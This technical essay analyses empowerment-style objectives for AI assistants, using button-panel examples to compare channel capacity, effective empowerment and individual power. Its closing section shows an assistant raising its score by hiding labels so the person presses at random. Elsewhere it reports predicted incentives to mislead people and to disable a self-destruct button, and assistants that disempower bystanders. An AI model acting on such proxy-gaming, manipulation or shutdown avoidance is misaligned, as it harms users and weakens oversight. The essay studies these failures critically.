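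Capacity and revelation put the same situation first in 57.8% of the groups. Two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The rest of the ranking also agreed fairly well, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. On average, the situation with the highest revelation had a higher capacity than about 98% of its group. The floor from attainment agreed with revelation less often, putting the same situation first in 41.8% of the groups.

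Agreement between capacity and revelation fell as the situations grew, from a τ of 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Real kitchens have many more outcomes and actions. The simulation's design also favoured agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, because it had no idle switches or crossed wires. The simulated person also knew what every action did. The 57.8% figure is better read as a result for mild conditions than as an estimate for a deployed assistant.

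Experiments with trained assistants have so far compared empowerment with other objectives, not capacity with effective empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds in which an assistant helps one simulated person, the user, while another, the bystander, pursues their own goals. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random. This happened in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it pursued the user's goal. The difference was large only for assistants that could move boxes from a distance, and largest (27% against 96%) for those that could also freeze the bystander. The choice of objective therefore affects people the assistant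 isn't serving, at least when, as here, both people follow fixed path-planning policies and never adapt to the assistant. Yang and colleagues call their score effective empowerment, but their algorithm estimates influence by drawing everyone's moves uniformly at random. It measures neither the most influence the user could have nor the influence the user has through their own route-planning, so the results can't show whether maximising one or the other would have been better for the bystander.

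## Influence as goal attainment by a fallible person

Heitzig and Potham base their measure on whether people get what they were trying to get, which neither capacity nor effective empowerment captures. They take a wide range of possible goals and work out how likely the person would be to reach each one if they pursued it, given the mistakes they tend to make. This requires a goal-conditioned human policy, which is the assistant's model of how the person would act for each goal. For the panel of buttons, the model might be that someone who wants the study presses the study button nine times in ten and a wrong button otherwise.

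The idea first appeared in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). The formulas below are from their revised account of August 2026.

### From capabilities to power

A goal is a set of states in which the person has what they want, such as all the states in which the kitchen is open. The person's goal-attainment capability for goal g in state s is

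- C_g(s) = 1 if s already attains g
- C_g(s) = 0 if the interaction has ended without attaining g
- C_g(s) = γ_h · (expected value of C_g(s′)) in all other states

Here s′ is the next state when the person acts as the model predicts for goal g and the assistant follows its own policy. The discount γ_h, between 0 and 1, makes later success count for less. Capability is therefore the discounted probability that the person reaches the goal.

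The person's capability can be calculated backwards from the last press. Suppose they want to open the study, the study button works half the time, the panel allows two presses, and γ_h = 0.9. Before the last press, their capability is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Before the first press, it is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.65, because they can see if the wrong room has opened and try again.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on a list:

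I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, summed over the goals g

If the person can reach k of the goals for certain and none of the others, their individual power is log₂ k bits (ignoring the discount, as the examples below do unless they give one). The measure is in effect a count of reachable goals, with uncertain ones counting for less.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions that they think any such count should meet. For example, relabelling the goals should not change the result, a goal the person has no chance of reaching should add nothing, and power in two unconnected situations should add up. Their conditions on capability allow more than one form, and they describe the discounted probability as a pragmatic choice of the simplest one that fits.

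Individual power treats unused options differently from both capacity and effective empowerment. Someone who knows all eight buttons but only ever wants the kitchen has no effective empowerment, but their individual power is 3 bits, because they would press the study button if they wanted the study. An assistant that let the other seven buttons fail would reduce their individual power to zero. Someone who knows only the kitchen and study buttons has 1 bit of individual power at the same panel, and labelling the buttons would raise that to 3 bits. Capacity is 3 bits in all these cases except the one with the broken buttons.

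### How much reliability counts

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much the measure favours certainty. A goal that the person would reach half the time counts half as much as a certain one at ζ = 1, and a quarter as much at ζ = 2. Two certain options are worth 1 bit at any ζ, while four options that each work half the time are worth 1 bit at ζ = 1 but 0 bits at ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham require power to rise when a person becomes more capable of reaching an easy goal and less capable of reaching a harder one by the same amount, which is possible only if ζ is above 1.

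This requirement can make individual power misrank options in the same way as capacity. The earlier example compared a panel with two reliable rooms to one with three rooms at 80% each. Capacity favoured the reliable panel, which is the wrong ranking for a person equally likely to want any of the three rooms. At ζ = 1, individual power favours the faulty panel, by 1.26 bits to 1. At ζ = 2 it favours the reliable panel, by 1 bit to 0.94, as capacity does. The ranking switches at ζ = 1.82.

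The choice between assistant X (eight working buttons, two of them faulty) and assistant Y (only two working buttons, both reliable) also depends on ζ, which the designer has to choose. For a person who knows only the kitchen and study buttons, X gives 0.70 bits of individual power at ζ = 2 and Y gives 1 bit. If the person might also find the right button for an unfamiliar room when they want that room, individual power takes that chance into account, and X scores higher than Y once the chance passes 25%. At ζ = 1, a chance of just over 3% is enough.

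Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, mainly for symmetry. A person who can open any of k rooms has log₂ k bits of power. If a room opens at random whatever the person does, their power is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ = 2. This value also simplifies the formulas. Neither reason is evidence about how people would trade a few certain options against a larger number of uncertain ones.

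(Negative values can arise only when the current state attains none of the goals on the list. Heitzig and Potham normally require that every state attain at least one, which keeps power at zero or above, but they drop the requirement in some of their examples, and the panel examples here do the same.)

### Individual power and capacity

Individual power is never lower than capacity when the person makes a single choice, every possible outcome is a goal, ζ is 1, and the person always picks the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

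The proof uses the earlier result that, for any reference distribution, capacity is at most the largest divergence of a button's outcome distribution from it. For each outcome, take the best chance that any button has of producing it, and let Z be the sum of these best chances. A fully rational person's individual power is then log₂ Z. Let the reference distribution give each outcome its best chance divided by Z. Each outcome's best chance is then Z times its reference probability, so no button can produce an outcome with more than Z times that probability. Every divergence is therefore at most log₂ Z, and so is capacity.

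On the panel with the loose wire, the best chance of reaching the goal is 1 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the study. Individual power is therefore log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.32 bits.

The inequality can fail when the person makes mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 stands at the panel with eight working buttons, and values whichever room they want at 1 and the others at 0. They open the right room 51% of the time, so at ζ = 1 their individual power is log₂(8 × 0.51) ≈ 2.04 bits, while capacity is still 3 bits. If they press buttons at random, their individual power is zero.

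It can also fail for a perfectly rational person if ζ is above 1. Heitzig and Potham's limit then applies only to an adjusted capacity, which subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. If a panel opens one of eight rooms at random whatever the person presses, its ordinary capacity is zero, but the person's individual power at ζ = 2 is −3 bits.

### How many options to offer

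An assistant that maximises capacity adds options whenever it can. Heitzig and Potham work out what theirs would do if it had to choose the number of options, k, for a Boltzmann-rational person. Each option leads for certain to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal. The person picks the option they want with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

since the right option has weight e^β and each of the other k − 1 has weight 1. All k goals have the same capability, so

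I = log₂(k · p^ζ) = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ e^β − ζ · log₂(e^β + k − 1)

More options raise log₂ k but also make mistakes more likely. Power is highest where the two effects balance, which is where 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Solving for k gives

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

For β = 2 and ζ = 2 this is 6.39, and six options score very slightly higher than seven.

| Options | Capacity | Chance of getting what one wants | Individual power (ζ = 2) |
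|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.88 | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 2.58 bits | 0.60 | 1.09 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.51 | 1.08 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 0.10 | −0.50 bits |

The menu of 64 has the highest capacity and is nearly useless to this person. Effective empowerment would also be highest for this menu if the person were equally likely to want each option, because their mistakes would leave their choices evenly spread and the score would again be log₂ k. Goal revelation, which accounts for mistakes, is highest for a menu of five.

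The figure of six is much less secure than the general point. With β = 2, the best menu has about 64 options at ζ = 1.1 and about three at ζ = 3. At ζ = 1 there is no best size, because power rises with every added option, though more and more slowly. With ζ = 2, the best menu has two options at β = 1 and 19 at β = 3.

The result also depends on how the person makes mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, every extra option makes a mistake more likely, however irrelevant the option is. In the same paper, Heitzig and Potham also use a model in which the person makes a mistake with a fixed probability ε. If ε does not depend on the menu's length, power rises without limit as options are added, and their assistant would offer as many as a capacity maximiser. People probably fall somewhere between the two models, since finding one name among 64 is easy in an alphabetical list and hard in a jumbled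 one. The advice to keep menus short follows from the assumption that long menus cause mistakes, which the measure can only quantify.

### Asking before acting

Suppose the assistant can open either the kitchen or the study, and the choice is final. The person wants one of them but presses the wrong button with probability ε at every step. The assistant can commit to waiting for an order and k − 1 confirmations before it acts. If the person fails to confirm at any point, they start again.

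In each round, the person gives the right order and confirms it every time with probability (1 − ε)^k. With probability ε^k they give the wrong order and then mistakenly confirm it every time, which opens the wrong room. Otherwise the round fails and they try again, which happens with probability q = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k. Adding up all the rounds gives the capability for either room:

C = γ_h^k · (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k · q)

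For ε = 0.1 and γ_h = 0.99, the results are:

| Confirmations | Capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.958 |
| 3 | 0.941 |

One question removes most of the errors, because the person would have to slip twice in a row to get the wrong room. With further questions, the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of fewer mistakes. (With the same values, the assistant in the 2025 paper asks twice, but the formula gives one question.) The choice of ζ makes no difference here, since both rooms have the same capability.

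The formula also gives sensible results in extreme cases. If the person makes mistakes 20% to 40% of the time, the assistant should ask twice. If they press at random, it should not ask, because their answers carry no information. An impatient person with γ_h = 0.9 and a 10% error rate is better off if the assistant obeys at once.

Heitzig and Potham give another reason for asking, which is that the person keeps the power to decide until the assistant does something irreversible. The worked example leaves this reason out because its assistant cares only about the person's power at the start. An assistant could not use this reason as an excuse to ask forever, since an order it never carries out attains nothing.

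An assistant that maximises capacity over the final room has no reason to ask. One press is enough to choose between two rooms, so the capacity is already 1 bit, the maximum. The person's slips don't lower it, because capacity assumes that they act optimally. If the score discounts later outcomes, asking lowers the score.

This conclusion depends on treating a slip as something the person does. A designer could instead treat the intended press as the action and the slip as a fault in the channel, like the loose wire. Capacity would then be 0.53 bits without a question and at least 0.90 bits with one (leaving out the discount), so a capacity maximiser would ask. But the designer would need an error rate, and therefore a model of the person, which calculating capacity does not otherwise require.

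### More than one person

The assistants in Disempower-Grid often reduced a bystander's influence while raising the user's. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this by combining everyone's individual power into one score:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h(s)), summed over all people h

With ξ = 1, a person with 1 bit of power contributes 0.5 to the sum and a person with no power contributes 1. Two people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1. If one of them loses that bit, their contribution alone is 1, so the sum stays above 1 however much power the assistant gives the other. Higher values of ξ protect the least powerful more strongly. The assistant then aims for a high score over time, with similar protection against periods of low power.

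The rule for combining people is thus the reverse of the rule for combining one person's goals. The assistant gains by moving power from stronger people to weaker ones, but it also gains by moving one person's capability from less certain goals to more certain ones. If it could take parts from one half-working button to make another work perfectly, then at ζ = 2 the person's individual power would rise from −1 bit to zero, even though they would permanently lose access to one of the two rooms.

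### What the designer has to supply

All these results require someone to provide a model of the person's behaviour. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person follows habit with some probability and otherwise makes a Boltzmann-rational choice. They suggest estimating β from observations, though recovering such a model from behaviour raises the same difficulties as inferring goals. β can also vary with the situation, which would give the assistant a reason to present decisions to people in situations where they think clearly.

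The 2025 paper acknowledges that its example model was not chosen for realism alone, but also to give the assistant the right incentives. The modelled person expects the assistant to take the worst action that it has not ruled out. Few people are that wary of a kitchen robot, but the assumption rewards an assistant for making promises, for example by labelling its buttons. However, the same model also has to predict how often people succeed, and a model chosen for its incentives may do this badly.

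A wrong estimate of β leads to bad help. Suppose the assistant thinks β is 3 when it is really 2. It offers 19 options and calculates that the person has 2.40 bits of power, but the person gets what they want only 29% of the time and has 0.69 bits. With six options, they would have had 1.09 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of the world and the people in it. The score is higher when the model represents people as better at reaching their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that individual power's guarantee about goal revelation applies to a real person only as far as the model of that person is accurate.

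The list of goals matters just as much. Suppose it contains ten dishes to cook in the kitchen and one goal for each of the other seven rooms. If only the kitchen opens, the person has log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of power, but if only the other seven rooms open, they have log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits. The assistant would favour the kitchen because somebody described it in more detail. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would avoid collecting data on any one person's goals.

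They also consider removing the choice by treating every possible state as a goal, but this brings back the problem with the board of switches. Individual power favours the doors when only the four rooms count as goals, but it favours the switches, as capacity does, when every final arrangement counts.

### Predictions and evidence

Heitzig and Potham predict several other behaviours from similarly small models. Their assistant would commit in advance to how it will react, because people can plan better when they know this. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, so it is little evidence about fallible ones. The assistant would usually leave its pause button working, unless the person was likely to press it often or relied heavily on its help. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because the person would lose its help permanently. They also expect it might mislead people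 about one another if that increased those people's power. They consider some of these incentives possibly undesirable.

The menu and confirmation results are theorems about one simulated chooser, not observations of how a trained assistant treats people. The only experiment with the measure, in the 2025 paper, tests neither result. It placed a simulated person behind a locked door in a small grid where every open square was a possible goal, with ζ set to 2 and both discounts to 0.99. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way without being told where the person wanted to go. Unlocking the door would also raise channel capacity, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the two measures. It also included no assistant trained on another objective for comparison.

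The 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper, along with methods for estimating the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the scores in 50,000 simulated situations, but those simulations don't replace the experiments because they set ζ to 1 and made the person perfectly rational. A more direct test would be to give people menus of different lengths, ask them to find particular items, and check whether their success falls as the Boltzmann model predicts.

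## What each measure assumes about human rationality

Heitzig and Potham's advice to keep menus short follows from one model of how people make mistakes. Other ways of helping also depend on assumptions about the person, even when these don't appear in their formulas. The table compares the assumptions.

| Method | What the designer must know about the person | Can behaviour reveal it? | What happens if it is wrong |
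|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | How their wants turn into behaviour | Not without assumptions about what counts as a mistake | The assistant pursues the wrong goal, possibly the opposite one |
| Channel capacity | Only which actions are open to them | Nothing needs estimating | The real person can't use the options the assistant protects, or misuses them |
| Effective empowerment | How they will act alongside each assistant under comparison | Yes for the current assistant, and only by trial for a new one | The assistant serves habits the person no longer has |
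| Individual power | How they would act for every goal on the list | Only when somebody knows which goal they are pursuing | The assistant counts goals the person cannot reach, or neglects ones they can |

### One record, three people

These entries reflect the fact that the same behaviour can fit different pairings of wants and planning, as it does for the person who presses the kitchen button every day at noon, whose behaviour fits three. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even if an observer knows a person's policy and the environment perfectly, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. This is because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

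Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Doubling every reward changes no preference, and watching a person who acts optimally in enough different environments can settle much of the rest. More environments don't help when the person may be irrational. A planner that does the reverse of what a sensible planner would do, given a reward function with every sign flipped, behaves the same in every environment as the sensible planner with the original rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

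Here are the three readings at the panel with eight working buttons, with the eight rooms as the list of possible goals:

| Reading of the noon presses | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the kitchen and plans well | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Would press that button whatever they wanted | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Loathes the kitchen and picks what they like least | 3 bits | 0 bits | −∞ (no goal within reach) |

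Capacity depends only on the panel, and effective empowerment depends only on the panel and the person's presses, so neither changes with how the presses are interpreted. Individual power does change, because it relies on a goal-conditioned human policy. Such a policy is a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and behaviour alone does not determine the planner.

One way to learn about the planner is to give the person a goal. If asked to open the study, the sensible person presses the study button, the creature of habit presses the kitchen button, and the perverse person presses anything but the study button. This works only if the person adopts the goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call a normative assumption, one that observation cannot establish. People may also be better or worse at a task they were given than at one they care about.

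A designer also cannot simply ask people when they are being irrational, because the answer depends on whom one asks and when. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's finding that people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They also cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, more for chocolate than for wine. A full model of the person would need to include the size of every such effect.

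### Small mistakes about people

No designer will have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how much harm a nearly correct one does. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. For example, people discount the future differently from the standard models and respond to risk when those models predict they won't. In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

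That conclusion depends on how one measures the error. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. Comparing reward functions number by number doesn't work, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing the ranking, and two reward functions with tiny values can be numerically close but rank everything in opposite orders.

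A panel with two buttons shows how a small mistake can grow. Suppose a person slightly prefers the study, and by the Boltzmann model would press its button 51% of the time. The kitchen button is closer to hand, though, and picks up two extra presses in every hundred, so the record shows the kitchen at 51%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the kitchen is worth more by

ln(0.51 / 0.49) / β = 0.04 / β

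The inferred ranking is the reverse of the true one. How much this matters to the person depends on β, and we can't tell β from the button presses. The person presses the two buttons almost equally often. If β is 1, they hardly care about the difference between the rooms, but if β is 0.04, they are very erratic and value the rooms a full point apart.

The same error has almost no effect on effective empowerment. A 51:49 split gives 0.9997 bits whichever room has the larger share, and capacity is 1 bit regardless. Individual power changes little if the designer misjudges a success rate by two percentage points. But designers will often have to predict success rates in unobserved situations, such as a longer menu, where a modest error in β can matter a great deal.

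This robustness applies only to the calculation. Skalse and Abate discuss errors such as a wrong belief about which options the person was choosing between, which earlier research found could be catastrophic for inferring rewards. If someone has never learned that the panel opens the library, an observer who assumes that person knows all eight buttons will conclude that they don't want the library. Effective empowerment involves no such inference, but an assistant that maximises it would still neglect the library button.

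### Habits under a new assistant

Effective empowerment needs the human policy, which an assistant can observe. Choosing between assistants also requires predicting how the person would behave alongside each one, because the scores depend on that behaviour. For example, two people may have identical records of pressing the kitchen button, one because she wants the kitchen and the other from habit. If an assistant swaps the positions of the kitchen and study buttons, the first will probably find the new button, while the second will end up in the study.

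ESR, the algorithm from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, deals with this by acting with the person, measuring again and adjusting. It therefore tends to correct a mistaken forecast about the person, provided that the assistant tries the change and the person gets a chance to respond. It may not correct a mistake about whether the person likes the kitchen, because the sensible person and the perverse one both follow the kitchen button to its new place, and the assistant cannot tell them apart by trying things out.

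That distinction does not affect the effective empowerment score, so the designer can ignore it. But a real person may take weeks to settle into new habits. An assistant trained entirely on old records avoids the wait by assuming that the person will keep behaving as before.

This problem is harder for individual power. Its designer must predict behaviour under new assistants and also for goals the person doesn't hold, perhaps because nobody has ever had a reason to want them. Ordinary use won't produce a record of someone trying to reach a room they have no interest in.

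### A bound on reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* goes beyond measuring influence and offers a guarantee that influence benefits the person. The researchers believe it is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. In Theorem 3.1, the person has a reward function R, drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and J is the total discounted reward they collect, averaged over those possibilities and over starting states. For γ close enough to 1 and any β above 0, the claim is

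√E ≤ (β / e) · J

where E is effective empowerment, e is about 2.718, and the information is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Turned around, it promises that a person with high effective empowerment collects at least a certain amount of reward. It rests on four assumptions:

- The person is Boltzmann-rational, and chooses in full knowledge of how the assistant behaves.
- Every state is equally likely to matter to them. The rewards come from a uniform distribution over all the ways of dividing a fixed total among the states, shifted so that the average reward is zero.
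- The world is ergodic, which here means that some pair of policies gives every state a positive chance of occurring.
- The horizon is long, so that γ is close to 1.

The proof in the appendix has four steps.

1. Add up the influence of the individual actions. The total is at most the information that a long run of actions gives about the distant future.
2. Fix the person's reward function. This also fixes their behaviour, and in an ergodic world the distant future then no longer depends on what they do today. Today's actions can therefore be informative about the distant future only by being informative about R, so the information they give about it is at most the information they give about R.
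3. Limit how much the actions can reveal about R. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing among k options with values between 0 and 1 has an entropy of at least log k − (β/e)², so their choice reveals at most (β/e)².
4. Replace (β/e)² with (β/e · J)², and take the square root.

The second step makes the score at a long horizon closer to a measure of goal revelation than of control. A press counts because it reveals the person's aims, which predict where the person will be much later, rather than because of what the press does.

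The step also requires a stronger condition than the stated form of ergodicity. With the panel that stops working after the first press and leaves the chosen room open for good, every room can occur, so the stated condition holds if it refers to the starting state. But the first press still determines which room is open in the distant future, whatever the person's reward function. The proof therefore doesn't cover permanent choices, which are often the ones people care about most.

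### Where the proof fails

The limit in the third step is correct, but the last step is wrong. It uses J, which is at most 1, to lower that limit, and the proof doesn't justify this. A single press on the eight-button panel is a counterexample. If the person has β = 3 and is equally likely to want any room, a press reveals 1.45 bits, or 1.005 nats, about which room they want. The limit from the third step is (3/e)² = 1.22 nats, which is above 1.005. They get the room they want 74% of the time, so replacing 1 with their average reward lowers the limit to 0.67 nats, which is below 1.005.

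The theorem's conclusion can fail too. Suppose a panel has a kitchen button and a study button and resets after every press, so all four assumptions hold. The reward is scaled to keep its total over the whole future bounded, so each press matters less to the total as γ approaches 1. Since the person's β stays fixed, their preference affects their presses less and less, and in the limit they press at random.

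| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment, E | 0.050 nats | 0.005 nats |
| √E | 0.22 | 0.071 |
| Average reward, J | 0.020 | 0.0025 |
| (β/e) · J, with β = 3 | 0.022 | 0.0027 |

The left side of the inequality is ten times the right side at γ = 0.9 and 26 times at γ = 0.99, so a longer horizon makes the violation worse. The proof establishes an inequality only between the limits of the two sides as γ approaches 1. Here both limits are zero, so the proof doesn't show that the inequality holds for any γ below 1.

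The theorem might seem to survive if the rewards are not shifted to average zero. The right side at γ = 0.9 then rises to 0.57 and the inequality holds. But it holds because a person who presses at random already collects half of the reward available, so it no longer shows that influence did them any good. (The paper's printed formula shifts the rewards by more than its description, "uniform with zero mean", implies. Taken literally, it makes J negative at long horizons, and the inequality fails again.)

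The same ingredients do give a weaker bound. Let p be the Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities over k options, and let Q be the value of each option. Then

log k − H(p) = β · (average of Q under p) − log(average of e^(βQ) over all options)

The last term is at least β times the plain average of Q, because the logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. It follows that

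information about the goal ≤ β · (average reward − reward from choosing at random)

For the eight-button panel at β = 3, the right side is 3 × (0.74 − 0.125) = 1.85 nats, which is above 1.005. So if a Boltzmann-rational person's choices reveal a lot about their goals, the person must be doing better than chance. This links benefit to goal revelation, not to effective empowerment, which also counts the person's mistakes.

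### Why the guarantee needs a rational person

ESR uses no reward function, no β and no assumption about which states matter, but the theorem needs all three. It needs them because "benefit" means that the person gets more of what they want, and the data ESR learns from doesn't show what that is.

The sensible person and the perverse one behave identically with every assistant, so ESR learns the same networks from both and trains the same assistant. When rewards average zero, the perverse person loses whatever the sensible person gains from that assistant. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that the assistant does good, and any guarantee has to assume that the person isn't perverse. Boltzmann rationality does this by assuming that people are more likely to take better actions than worse ones.

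Perverse people in this sense are a philosopher's device, and excluding them is no great sacrifice. The trouble is that Boltzmann rationality excludes many ordinary people as well. Random slips are not a problem, since they only lower β and weaken the guarantee. Errors that go in the same direction every time are different:

- **Misunderstanding the controls.** Someone who always presses the button next to the one they want reveals their goal completely, which is 2.08 nats, and never gets the right room. Even the weaker bound requires them to do better than chance, so it fails for every β.
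- **Short-sightedness.** The theorem's person gives next year nearly as much weight as today. Someone who always takes the nearer reward may be highly predictable and still do badly over the long run.
- **Unfamiliarity with the assistant.** The theorem's person already knows what the assistant will do. A person with a new kitchen robot does not, and may go on misjudging it for some time.

The assumption about rewards, that every state is equally likely to matter, is also an assumption about people. It implies that someone is as likely to want an arrangement of idle switches on a wall as an open kitchen. The researchers say that other reward distributions need a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to care about. Supplying that term would mean estimating what people want, which the method was designed to avoid.

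An assumption of this kind may well be reasonable, since people usually choose better options more often than worse ones, and an assistant that helps most people most of the time is worth having. But it is a claim about people that needs evidence, as it would in inverse reinforcement learning. Effective empowerment lets the designer train the assistant without making this claim, though the designer still needs it to justify the assistant.

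### Fences and drugs

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that a long enough horizon removes most of these difficulties. He observes that knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with almost any long-term goal, and concludes that an AI needs no detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us." He adds that the values least connected to empowerment are also the most likely to change over the coming centuries, so building today's version of them into an AI could be disastrous.

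One critic replied that people are not rational, and that an AI might empower them to make mistakes. We put fences at the top of stairs, restrict the sale of dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets to keep fingers off live wires, and each measure removes an option to protect people from themselves. Cannell answered that these measures are trade-offs within empowerment. Death and disability destroy nearly all of a person's options and addiction destroys many, so giving up the chance to take an addictive drug may increase a person's power in the long run.

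The critic replied that this holds only if one models the person as irrational. A perfectly rational person would never carelessly fall down the stairs or take a drug they would regret, so the fence and the ban wouldn't help them. Cannell denied that a model of irrationality is necessary. A child doesn't understand the stairs, but the AI does, and if it calculates the child's empowerment with its own better model of the world, it will put up the fence.

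Suppose a panel has eight buttons with distinct outcomes, and a ninth button dispenses a drug that leaves the person unable to use the panel ever again. Taking the drug is another distinct outcome, so the ninth button raises the panel's capacity from 3 bits to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Removing an option never raises capacity at a given moment. But capacity is zero after the person takes the drug, so an assistant that adds up capacity over time has to consider how likely the person is to take it.

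| How often the person presses the drug button | Total with the button, γ = 0.9 | Total with the button covered |
|---|---|---|
| Never, like an ideal user | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| On 10% of presses | 16.7 | 30.0 |

The assistant covers the button as soon as the chance of pressing it exceeds about 0.6% per press. So the critic is right that the assistant needs to know something about the person. A better model of stairs or drugs is not enough, because an ideal user with the same knowledge would leave the button alone. But the assistant only needs to forecast what the person will do, and it can base that forecast on a record of their behaviour without deciding whether a press is a mistake. Cannell is therefore right that it doesn't need a theory of irrationality.

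But that forecast is a human policy, so the assistant no longer relies on capacity alone. Cannell accepts something close to this elsewhere in the essay. He points out that each of us could, in principle, type a string of characters that would give us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by capacity, we already have that money, though no one could work out the string. He suggests counting only the states that a person is likely to reach or could reach, which requires a realistic model of their abilities.

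Without a theory of mistakes, the measure also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. The table would be the same if the person pressed the ninth button on purpose, after long reflection, because they had finished with the panel. An assistant that measures only the loss of options will cover the button either way. Commenters on the essay raised the cases of tourists who board a submarine, protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and a person who decides after centuries of life to end it. Cannell responded to the last case by arguing that a fully aligned AI would prevent suicide too, since most people would choose to have their suffering removed if they could. Another commenter objected that several countries permit euthanasia, and that it can be the right choice.

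The length of the planning horizon also matters. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial assistant tried to keep another agent's options open. With a short horizon, the assistant blocked the agent from entering a tunnel that offered few options but had a large reward at the end. With a longer horizon, the assistant got out of the way. When a commenter cited the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing, Cannell similarly argued that hovering maximises options only over the few seconds that the game lasts.

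A longer horizon helps when the person gives up options now to have more later. It doesn't help when someone spends a hundred dollars on a good dinner, because the money is gone and the dinner creates no later options. Cannell concedes that an agent maximising only a person's long-term empowerment would always oppose the dinner, and he proposes learning people's short-term values directly and using empowerment for the rest. He thinks short-term values are much easier to learn than long-term ones. But the agent would have to learn them from what people do, and a person who always orders the expensive dinner may love it or may regret it every time.

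## How an assistant can raise its score by changing the person

An assistant that watches what people do also affects what they do. If a robot always fetches the onions, its owner will eventually stop fetching them, and if a panel loses its labels, the person using it will press different buttons. Behaviour shaping is any such change in the human policy, from teaching to manipulation. Effective empowerment depends on the human policy, so behaviour shaping can raise it without changing the person's options.

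One can separate the two sources of a rise. Let I(π, W) be the influence, at a single state, of a person with policy π acting through channel W. If the channel changes from W₀ to W₁ while the person's policy changes from π₀ to π₁, then

I(π₁, W₁) − I(π₀, W₀) = [I(π₀, W₁) − I(π₀, W₀)] + [I(π₁, W₁) − I(π₀, W₁)]

The first bracket is the channel part, which measures how much more the person's actions matter when their behaviour is held fixed. The second bracket is the behaviour part.

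Suppose a person uses the kitchen and study buttons equally often, and one press in ten opens the other room instead. The assistant repairs the wiring, and the person starts using two more buttons, so they now use four equally often. Their influence rises from 0.53 bits to 2 bits. The repair accounts for 0.47 bits of the rise and the new habits for 1 bit.

The split of the gain between the repair and the new habits depends on which behaviour we hold fixed. If we hold the new habits fixed, only half the presses go through the faulty buttons, so the repair accounts for 0.23 bits and the new habits for 1.23. An advantage of holding the old behaviour fixed is that the assistant had no chance to influence it.

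### Hiding the labels

The behaviour part can be large even when the assistant only does harm. For example, suppose a person who only ever wants the kitchen uses the panel with eight working buttons. When the buttons are labelled, the person presses the right one every time. An assistant then removes the labels, and the person, who never memorised the layout, presses at random. The figures below are calculated from the definitions, not measured in an experiment.

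| | Labels on | Labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Presses that open the kitchen | 100% | 12.5% |
| Channel capacity | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Individual power (ζ = 2) | 3 bits | −3 bits |

The wiring is the same in both columns, so capacity doesn't change, the channel part is zero, and the whole gain of 3 bits comes from the person's confusion. Individual power falls by 6 bits, because a person who presses at random has only one chance in eight of reaching whichever room they want.

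The labelled panel scores zero because the person is predictable. If the person is instead equally likely to want any of the eight rooms, the score is 3 bits with the labels on, and still 3 bits with the labels gone and the person pressing at random. The assistant neither gains nor loses by removing the labels, although without them the person gets the wrong room seven times in eight.

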